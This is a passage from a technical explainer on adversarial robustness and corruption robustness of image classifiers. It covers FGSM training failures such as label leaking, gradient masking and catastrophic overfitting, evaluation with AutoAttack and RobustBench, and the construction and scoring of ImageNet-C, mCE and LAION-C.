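The 17.9% error rate shows only that the new network's adversarial robustness was no higher than about 82%, and the test used the same one-step attack as the training. In the 2014 experiments, FGSM images made for the original network, which had no adversarial training, caused 19.6% errors on the new one, more than the 17.9% from images made with the new network's own gradient. Since an image fails if either attack works, the true error rate was at least 19.6%, and the two attacks together could have caused errors on up to 37.5% of images.

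That result is odd, because an attacker who can see the network's weights should do better than one who cannot. The network's gradient may have become unreliable for finding inputs that the network misclassifies. Later experiments on larger networks showed how this happens.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet and trained a network on FGSM images. Its accuracy was 76.6% on unaltered photographs and 88.7% after an FGSM attack at 8/255. Adversarial robustness can never exceed clean accuracy, so the second figure cannot be the network's adversarial robustness.

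A network can learn to infer the correct label from the pattern of the attack, an effect called label leaking. In the linear classifier that separates threes from sevens, for example, the attack adds one pattern of +ε and −ε to every seven and the opposite pattern to every three, so the pattern alone is enough to identify the digit.

Two comparisons support this explanation. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label, as when it took one step towards the least likely class. It also disappeared when the attack took many steps, probably because the resulting patterns are more varied and harder to recognise.

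| Training images | Attack in the test | Clean | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step, least likely class | One step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| One step, least likely class | Many steps, least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Clean only | Many steps, least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

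Removing the leak makes the score plausible, but the score still overstates robustness. The network trained on the least-likely-class attack kept 72.0% accuracy against that attack at 16/255, about five points below its clean accuracy. When the same attack took many steps, accuracy fell to 1.5%, barely above the 0.7% of a network with no adversarial training. Against the repeated form of ordinary FGSM, the adversarially trained network scored 23.2%, slightly below the other network's 25.9%.

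Kurakin and colleagues retested the 2014 maxout network and found that it also leaked labels, though far less. They count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. At ε = 0.3, this happened for 79 of the 10,000 test digits. Leaking therefore explains very little of the fall from 89.4% to 17.9%.

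For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction, which removes the leak. FGSM images made this way don't work well for training. A network trained on them scored 40.0% under ordinary FGSM at 16/255, compared with 36.7% for a network that had seen no attacked images.

### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why one-step training can fail even without leaked labels. Training lowers the loss on the images the one-step attack produces, and this can happen in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no change within the budget raises the loss much, or its loss can become so irregular near each image that the one-step attack picks a direction that raises it only slightly. Nothing in the training objective favours the first outcome over the second. The second is an example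 of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer lead an attack to errors that still exist nearby.

Another one-dimensional margin shows the effect:

$$m(t)=1-\frac{t}{4}+\frac{t}{2}\,e^{-t^2}.$$

Without the last term, the margin falls steadily and the network errs at every $t$ above 4. The last term adds a small ripple around the original image, which is negligible beyond about $t=2$ in either direction but reverses the slope at $t=0$. The network still errs between $t=4$ and $t=8$, but FGSM with a budget of 8/255 now moves in the wrong direction, to $t=-8$, where the margin is 3 and the network is more certain of the right answer than it was on the original image.

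PGD can fail in the same way. Starting from the original image with steps of 2, it moves to −2, then back to 0, and repeats these moves forever. A random start at $t=3$ escapes the ripple and reaches an error one step later, at $t=5$. About a quarter of random starts get stuck in this example, so a tester who tries only one could easily miss the error, while one who tries ten will almost certainly find it.

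Tramèr and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Inception v3 after training against the least-likely-class attack. On average, one step reached 19% of the loss that many steps reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step changes to the image, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. A flat loss could not explain this, because the adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's. Plots of the loss around individual photographs showed sharp curvature close to the image.

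They then repeated the 2014 comparison on a larger scale. The table gives error rates under a one-step attack towards the least likely class, at ε = 16/256. The attack used either the target network's own gradient or that of Inception v4, an unrelated ordinary network.

| Network under attack | Its own gradient | Inception v4's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 43.8% |
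| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial training | 21.4% | 31.0% |

Seeing the weights helps an attacker a good deal against the ordinary networks, but against the adversarially trained ones the attacker does better with another network's gradient. Attack images made with the adversarially trained Inception v3 are also weaker against other networks. They fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images made with the ordinary Inception v3. This means that training had partly weakened the attacks computed from the network's own gradient.

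Attackers without access to the weights can fool a network trained on one-step attacks by using one-step images made with a substitute network. Kurakin and colleagues had thought such training might protect against these attackers, because they had found that images from many-step attacks seldom fool other networks. An attacker with access to the weights can improve on plain FGSM by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues found this variant much stronger for the same total change to the image, on networks with and without adversarial training.

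Their remedy was to add attacked images from other, fixed networks to the training set. The network being trained does not affect those images, so it cannot make them weaker. One of their models won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which the attackers did not have its weights. The win is evidence that the model resists transferred images, but it does not show how the model fares against an attacker who can follow its gradients.

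### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM training in 2020 because PGD training is slow. They found that small details of the FGSM step determine whether a network is fairly robust or has no measurable robustness. The networks below were trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested with a PGD attack using 50 steps and ten random starts.

| Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
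|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

In both failures, the network trains only on changes of the largest allowed size and never on smaller ones. A step of 8/255 from the original image changes every pixel by the full budget, except where clipping reduces the change. A step of 16/255 from anywhere inside the budget does the same once the attack has cut the total change back to 8/255. The network can then behave like the first one-dimensional example, giving right answers at the end of the step but making errors on the way there. A random start with a shorter step produces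 changes of many sizes.

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting, and it happens suddenly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a training run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed at about the thirteenth pass through the training data, just as accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. Someone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had become much more robust. Checking FGSM accuracy on new test images would not have revealed the problem, because the network overfits to the attack, not to the training images. The paper also reports the collapse with a different one-step attack, so the problem is not limited to FGSM.

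A random start makes the collapse less likely but does not rule it out. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that it still happens occasionally with the recommended settings, and argues that success depends on whether the network can recover. In its test of this idea, FGSM training worked without a random start, beginning from the original image and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began.

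Another remedy, GradAlign, comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, describe it as a penalty on the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point $x+\delta$ within the budget:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big).$$

The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, which is when one step is a good guide to the whole region. It addresses the source of the failure directly but requires an extra gradient computation. Without such a measure, training from scratch can collapse at budgets as low as 7/255. The underlying cause is still being studied, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the network's weights.

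Wong and colleagues say that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. But when both methods used the same techniques for speeding up training, seven-step PGD reached 50.69% accuracy under attack and FGSM reached 46.06%, though PGD took almost six times as long to train. The claim of equal effectiveness rests on a comparison with an earlier PGD-trained network, which had a published accuracy of 45.80% but used a different design and was tested against a weaker attack.

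### AutoAttack and RobustBench

All these failures came to light when someone tried a better attack. Leaving the choice of attack to the inventor of a defence is therefore risky, since a poorly chosen step size can make the defence look good. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed procedure that needs no tuning by hand. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. The others, as *LipShiFT* (2025) describes them, are FAB-T, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square, a black-box attack. Square uses no gradients, so masked gradients cannot mislead it. (Accuracy in Gaussian noise is another check that involves no gradient.)

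RobustBench is a public leaderboard that made results comparable by ranking networks on their accuracy under a stated norm and budget, with AutoAttack as the standard test. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that progress towards full robustness on the leaderboard has levelled off in recent years, and expresses doubt that more data, larger networks and more computing power will be enough to close the gap.

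AutoAttack's scores are still upper bounds on robustness, because it misses some changes within the budget that cause errors. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* presents an attack that lets the change to an image temporarily exceed the budget during the search, then forces it back inside. On 105 robust networks, this attack found more errors than AutoAttack in a fraction of the computing time.

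Defences that behave randomly cause more trouble, and RobustBench does not accept them. An important example is diffusion-based purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and, ideally, the adversarial change. Each run gives a slightly different result, so a gradient from one run may be useless for the next. *Less is more*, a study of AutoAttack's components, describes the usual countermeasure of averaging the loss over many random runs before each step of the attack.

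The error can be large. On CIFAR-10, *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) puts the apparent gain in robustness from purification at about 70%, or 46% when the attack averages over random runs. With the randomness controlled, the gain was 23.7%. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, likewise conclude that researchers overrated purification because they computed its gradients incorrectly and used unsuitable test procedures.

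In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) computed an ordinary FGSM change, transformed it slightly and added it to the image. Networks that had done well against AutoAttack and standard FGSM were vulnerable to this variant, which seems to reverse the usual ranking of attacks.

What the result means depends on whether the transformed change stays within ε. An FGSM change consists almost entirely of the values +ε and −ε. Shifting it sideways or flipping it only rearranges those values, so its L∞ norm stays the same. Increasing its contrast would push it past ε. If the transformed changes stayed within ε, AutoAttack missed errors that a one-step method could find, and its scores for those networks were too high. If they exceeded ε, the networks failed on changes that the scores don't cover, so the scores could still be right.

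Amerehi and Healy's abstract does not give the size of the transformed change, so it is unclear whether the change stayed within AutoAttack's limits. They say that defences may generalise poorly beyond the attacks they were designed for, which fits a larger or different kind of change. It would be surprising if a single step regularly succeeded where AutoAttack's long searches had failed within the same limits. Purification may also explain the result, since the paper lists it as a subject and the randomness of purification can make AutoAttack's results unreliable. The finding is good evidence that a high score does not extend to every small alteration, but without the size of the change it is incomplete evidence against AutoAttack itself.

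### Where FGSM remains useful

FGSM is a weak search, but that does not matter when the attack succeeds. Hummel and colleagues measured 1.72% accuracy at ε = 0.30, which proves that their network was not robust at that budget, and the attack needed only one gradient per digit. Anyone testing an undefended network can start with FGSM and often won't need a stronger attack.

FGSM images also often fool other networks. Kurakin and colleagues tested images that had fooled one Inception network at 16/255 on other networks. FGSM images fooled the second network 47% to 59% of the time, repeated FGSM images 30% to 46%, and images from the repeated least-likely-class attack only 9% to 15%. Many-step attacks may transfer less well because they adapt too closely to one network's weights. FGSM's advantage over repeated FGSM is smaller if the attacker uses every altered image, not just those that fooled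 the first network, with error rates of 45% to 55% against 40% to 51%.

Some researchers choose weaker attacks on purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, uses FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack pushes nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. Scores vary more under the weaker attacks, but if almost every network is close to zero under the stronger one, that variation mainly reflects how hard the networks' errors are to find and is a doubtful basis for calling one network more robust than another. In two of the training set-ups that the paper compares, scores improved under FGSM and PGD but did not change under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

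Some researchers still test FGSM-trained networks with FGSM. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can check medical classifiers for weaknesses, uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test. It also trains some of the classifiers on FGSM images to harden them, and reports that these resist FGSM better than the others. Given the Inception v3 and CIFAR-10 results, that improvement could reflect robustness, masked gradients or both. A PGD test would help distinguish them.

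Zhao and Bagchi make the best recent case for training with FGSM, which they used to adapt existing networks to new tasks. They took a Swin transformer, a modern network design, that had already been adversarially trained on a large dataset, and fine-tuned it on smaller ones. A fast attack saves the most time in this setting. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network took 2.26 hours, while fine-tuning against seven-step PGD took 13.5 hours.

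Fine-tuning with plain FGSM, without a random start or penalty, did not collapse at 4/255 or 8/255. Averaged over several datasets, accuracy under PGD was 0.39 percentage points lower than after PGD fine-tuning at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, and FGSM took about a quarter of the training time. Adding a random start or GradAlign brought no benefit on Caltech256 at 8/255, and GradAlign took 51% longer. However, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 ended with almost no accuracy under PGD.

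When Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned every weight, the collapse returned at larger budgets, starting at 12/255. At 16/255, fine-tuning with FGSM lowered accuracy under PGD by ten points. When they trained only the final classification layer, the collapse did not appear even at 32/255. They suspect that a network with few adjustable weights cannot reshape its loss enough to mask its gradients, which would fit the account by Tramèr and colleagues.

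These savings depend on a starting network that someone else has already made robust using considerable computation. The test used a ten-step PGD attack, and the comparison used each run's best result during training. Ten steps are enough to expose the kind of collapse that Wong and colleagues found, so the stability is probably real. It is less certain that the gap of 1.39 points would stay as small under AutoAttack.

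## How noise and weather corruptions are made and scored

The tester chooses the distortions, sets their strength and decides how to average the results, and each choice affects the corruption score. Unlike a score under attack, this score does not depend on a search for errors.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation photographs. Every photograph therefore has 75 corrupted versions.

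| Group | Types of corruption |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, and elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Brightness belongs to the weather group because it varies with daylight. Many of the corruptions vary at random within a severity level. For example, the fog differs from one photograph to the next.

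The benchmark tests how well a network handles distortions absent from its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 types, and ask anyone who does so to report it. For tuning, they supply four extra types, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

CIFAR-10-C does the same for the small CIFAR-10 images, and researchers often report plain accuracy on it. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network that classified about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy on corrupted images ranged from 94.0% with brightening to 51.1% with frosted-glass blur, and averaged 76.3%. This average differs slightly from the standard one because it used speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.

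### Generating the noise

The machine-learning library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the public ImageNet-C code, which gives the settings for each severity. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Benchmark | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation σ | ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| | CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
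| Shot noise, light level $c$ | ImageNet-C | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| | CIFAR-10-C | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Impulse noise, share of values replaced | ImageNet-C | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| | CIFAR-10-C | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% |

Gaussian noise, which appears in photographs taken in poor light, adds an independent random number to each value:

$$x_i'=\mathrm{clip}\,(x_i+\sigma z_i),\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

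where clip cuts the result back to the range from 0 to 1.

Shot noise comes from the fact that light arrives in separate particles. The code treats a pixel of brightness $x_i$ as one that should receive $c\,x_i$ particles on average, draws a random count from the Poisson distribution with that average, and divides by $c$:

$$x_i'=\mathrm{clip}\,(n_i/c),\qquad n_i\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x_i).$$

Before clipping, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{x_i/c}$, so bright pixels vary more than dark ones and a black pixel stays black. For a mid-grey pixel, the standard deviation rises from 0.09 at severity 1 to 0.41 at severity 5. At severity 5 a white pixel averages only three particles, and after clipping every value in the picture is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

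Impulse noise leaves most values unchanged and sets the rest to 0 or 1, as faulty bits might. It treats red, green and blue separately, which produces coloured specks.

Severity levels are not comparable between datasets. Gaussian noise at severity 5 in CIFAR-10-C has a standard deviation of 0.10, which falls between severities 1 and 2 in ImageNet-C.

### Simulating fog, frost and snow

To make fog, the code first draws a random cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm. This starts from a coarse grid and repeatedly fills in the points between, giving each one the average of its neighbours plus a random shift. The shifts shrink by a fixed factor each time the grid becomes finer. If $f$ is the resulting pattern, scaled to run from 0 to 1, $a$ is the amount of fog and $m$ is the brightest value in the photograph, the foggy image is

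$$x'=\frac{m\,(x+a f)}{m+a}.$$

In ImageNet-C, $a$ rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. With $m=1$, the original picture keeps 40% of its contrast at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5, with the cloud pattern on top. Each refinement of the grid divides the size of the random shifts by 4 at severity 1 but only by about 2 at severity 5, which leaves more fine variation in the fog. Severities 3 and 4 have the same amount of fog and differ only in this divisor.

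Frost is a weighted sum of the picture and a random crop from a photograph of real frost. The weights are 1 and 0.4 at severity 1, and 0.6 and 0.75 at severity 5. (The code lists six frost photographs, but its random index can select only the first five.)

Snow takes more steps:

1. Fill a layer with Gaussian noise and enlarge it, so that single points become flakes.
2. Set every value below a threshold to zero, which leaves separate flakes.
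3. Blur the layer along a random, mostly downward direction to make the flakes streak.
4. Blend the photograph with a paler, greyer version of itself, giving the original a weight of 0.8 at severity 1 and 0.55 at severity 5.
5. Add the layer of flakes, and then add it again after turning it upside down.

None of these procedures uses the distance to objects in the scene, so the fog is no thicker over a distant hill than over a nearby dog.

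### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, the early ImageNet network mentioned above. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of a network $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

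and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network can improve its mCE just by making fewer errors on all images, clean ones included. Relative mCE therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}.$$

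One of the two measures can rise while the other falls. The example below uses AlexNet's real error rates, averaged over the severities, and two invented networks. For simplicity, it includes only two corruption types.

| | AlexNet | Older network | Newer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Error in Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 75% | 70% |
| Error under brightness | 56.5% | 40% | 33% |
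| mCE | 100 | 77.7 | 68.7 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 88.4 | 105.4 |

The newer network's corruption errors are 70/88.6 = 79.0% for noise and 33/56.5 = 58.4% for brightness, which average 68.7%. Noise adds 50 points to its clean error and brightness adds 13, compared with 45.1 and 13.0 for AlexNet, so its relative errors are 110.9% and 100%, which average 105.4%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes than the older one on every kind of image, but its error is ten points lower on clean images and only five points lower on noisy ones.

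### The 2019 findings

Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
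| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, but relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement under corruption came from better general accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

Plain error rates show the same thing. Multiplying each of ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's error rate on the same corruption type gives ResNet-50 an average error rate of about 61% on ImageNet-C, compared with 78.9% for AlexNet. Corruption lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 37 percentage points and AlexNet's by about 35.

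That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points, though. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it has less accuracy to lose. Under corruption it keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy, whereas ResNet-50 keeps about 51%, so the later network is clearly more robust by that measure. Neither measure is obviously the right one, but "barely changed" is fair only if the loss is measured in points.

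It also applies only to the series of models from AlexNet to ResNet. DenseNet and ResNeXt, which combine features from many layers or parallel branches, improved on both scores. DenseNet-121 had a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE, so better accuracy on clean images cannot explain its lower mCE.

### The baseline and the mix of corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich say any baseline could replace AlexNet, even a network that is always wrong, which would make mCE the plain average error. But the baseline sets the weight of each corruption type, so it can decide a close comparison. AlexNet's error is 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under brightness. Suppose network A's error is three points lower than network B's under impulse noise, two points higher under brightness, and the same on every other type. A has the lower average error, but B has the lower mCE, because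 two points out of 56.5 count for more than three out of 92.3.

Relative mCE exaggerates these differences. Brightness adds 13.0 points to AlexNet's clean error and impulse noise adds 48.8, so an extra point of error under brightness counts almost four times as much as one under impulse noise.

Studies may also use different baselines for mCE. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, uses 49 types of corruption, and its baseline is the model with the lowest accuracy on clean images. That was Gemma-3-12B for one set of questions and Molmo2-8B for another. The best scores on the two sets, 62.9% and 85.0%, are therefore percentages of different models' errors, and neither is comparable with an mCE based on AlexNet.

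Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions weighted by how often they occur in the world, but their benchmark gives all 15 types equal weight. Three are noises and four are blurs, so these two groups carry 47% of the weight. Halving a network's corruption error on the three noises, from 80% to 40%, lowers its mCE by eight points if its other errors stay the same.

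Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise and tested it on 11 of the other corruption types. Its average accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 45.0% for the same design trained without added noise. Shot and impulse noise, which closely resemble the noise used in training, accounted for 5.2 points of the 7.6-point gain.

Testing on a varied set of corruptions helps expose fixes that work for one corruption but harm other images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a standard noise-removal filter to images before ResNet-50 classified them, its mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect the filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise.

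### An artefact of the released files

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image has some JPEG damage on top of its named corruption. Ford and colleagues saw the effect of this compression when they ran the corruption code themselves and passed the images straight to the network without saving them. With Gaussian noise at severity 5, their noise-trained Inception v3 classified 57% of these uncompressed images correctly, compared with 10% of the released files. In their example, the network labels one noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed version "submarine" with 52%, though a person can hardly tell the two apart.

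| Average accuracy over five severities | Applied in memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ordinary training | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Gaussian noise, noise training | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise, ordinary training | 38.7% | 34.3% |
| Shot noise, noise training | 67.5% | 38.8% |

Almost all the benefit of noise training disappears when the test images are saved as JPEG files. For Gaussian noise, it shrinks from 27 points to less than four. JPEG compression works on blocks of pixels and coarsens their finest detail, so the noise no longer varies independently from pixel to pixel. The network had probably learned to handle only independent noise.

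For some corruptions, whether noise training helps or harms depends on the file format. On fog at severity 1, the ordinary network scored 67.3% and the noise-trained network 65.1% when the corruption was applied in memory, but they scored 61.3% and 62.9% on the released files. Contrast at severity 3 shows a similar reversal. A paper that uses the files and one that applies the corruptions in memory could therefore report opposite effects for the same training method. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem, because its files store the pixel values without compression.

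The copies differ in other ways too. TensorFlow distributes a regenerated version of ImageNet-C, and its release notes list corrections to the file encoding and to the order of cropping and resizing. YAMLE's copy replaces the original motion blur, and its frost function stops with an error on ImageNet-sized images. An ImageNet-C score is hard to interpret unless the paper states which copy it used.

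### Current scores on ImageNet-C

Larger training sets brought early progress. *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021) reported that pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of photographs, lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 65.8 but its clean error only from 23.9% to 22.4%.

The lowest score among recent results comes from *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a 7-billion-parameter network trained on images without labels. The researchers froze its weights, trained a linear classifier on its output using ordinary ImageNet photographs, and did the same for other large networks.

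| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

The results table does not label the score as an mCE. If it is one, with AlexNet as the baseline, then DINOv3's average error under corruption is about 15%, four points above its clean error. If it is a plain error rate, the gap is eight points. Either way, corruption raises DINOv3's error by far less than the 37 points it added to ResNet-50's. The five networks also differ much more under corruption than on clean images, so general accuracy does not explain which one does best.

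Differences in image resolution complicate comparisons with older results. The PyPI package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, which produces the corruptions, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, while DINOv3 was given images of 512 by 512.

Smaller networks still score much worse. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports ImageNet-C scores of 42.5 for its own 57-million-parameter network and 42.6 for the 99-million-parameter CAFormer-B36. Lower scores are better here too, since the paper counts 42.5 as the equal or better result.

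### Newer sets and the problem of familiar corruptions

ImageNet-C was meant to test networks on unfamiliar distortions, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it no longer does, because training sets collected from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images. A low error on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the test resembles the training data.

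The LAION-C paper offers three pieces of evidence. Searching LAION-400M, a large web collection, for the names of the corruptions and related ideas readily turned up pictures similar to the corrupted images. The performance of modern networks plateaued on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C, the paper's proposed replacement. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures the difference between the features a network extracts from two sets of images, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

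The search results are the most direct evidence, though they do not show how common such pictures are or how much they help in training. The difference in difficulty is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues made the strongest level of each distortion so severe that either people or a standard network could only guess, so LAION-C would be hard even for a network that had seen similar pictures. The distance of 40 includes any difference between ordinary ImageNet photographs and web pictures, so it does not measure the corruptions alone.

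Two earlier sets are closer in style to ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C-bar has ten other synthetic corruptions, such as blue noise, and ImageNet-3DCC has twelve, many of which account for scene depth. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small transformer networks on both sets at severity 5. Accuracy was between 47% and 51% on ImageNet-C-bar and between 41% and 43% on ImageNet-3DCC, so both sets are still hard for networks of that size.

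LAION-C uses distortions that would rarely occur on the web. It rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, shifts strips of it sideways, redraws it in short vertical lines, covers it with shapes or stickers, or alters its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths. There are 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", so random guessing is right about 6% of the time. For comparison, 19 people classified the images in a laboratory after seeing each one for 2.5 seconds.

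| Accuracy | All six distortions | Mosaic | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| EVA02-L | 66.8% | 53.6% | 93.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 53.1% | 29.1% |

These results weaken the claim that progress on ImageNet-C came only from familiarity with its corruptions. The EVA networks, which were trained on large datasets, outperformed the best person overall on distortions that were probably not in their training data. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected images. The two benchmarks also rank models similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means the benchmarks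 put roughly 83% of model pairs in the same order.

A network can score well on LAION-C without recognising objects as a person would. At the strongest level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks use what remains of the background. They also fine-tuned one large network on the six distortions, and its accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so the pictures evidently still contain usable information. Once a network has trained on these distortions, however, LAION-C no longer tests how it handles new ones, so Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

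## Why a small gradient step does more damage than larger random noise

Even the weakest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C moves an image further than an FGSM step of 8/255 does, yet it causes far fewer errors. This is because FGSM sets the direction of each pixel's change so that the effects on the loss add up, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

### Adding up and cancelling out

Take a linear classifier with $n$ pixel values and weights $w_i$. FGSM shifts its score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Now toss a coin for each pixel to decide whether it moves by +ε or −ε. Every pixel moves exactly as far as it did under FGSM, but the score changes by $\varepsilon\sum_i s_i w_i$, where each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random. The average of this sum is zero, and half of all draws push the score the right way. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same fact to explain why adding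 noise to training images is an inefficient defence. The coin tosses are independent, so their variances add up, and the standard deviation of the shift is ε times the Euclidean length of the weights. The attack therefore beats a typical random draw by a factor of

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|}{\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}=\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}.$$

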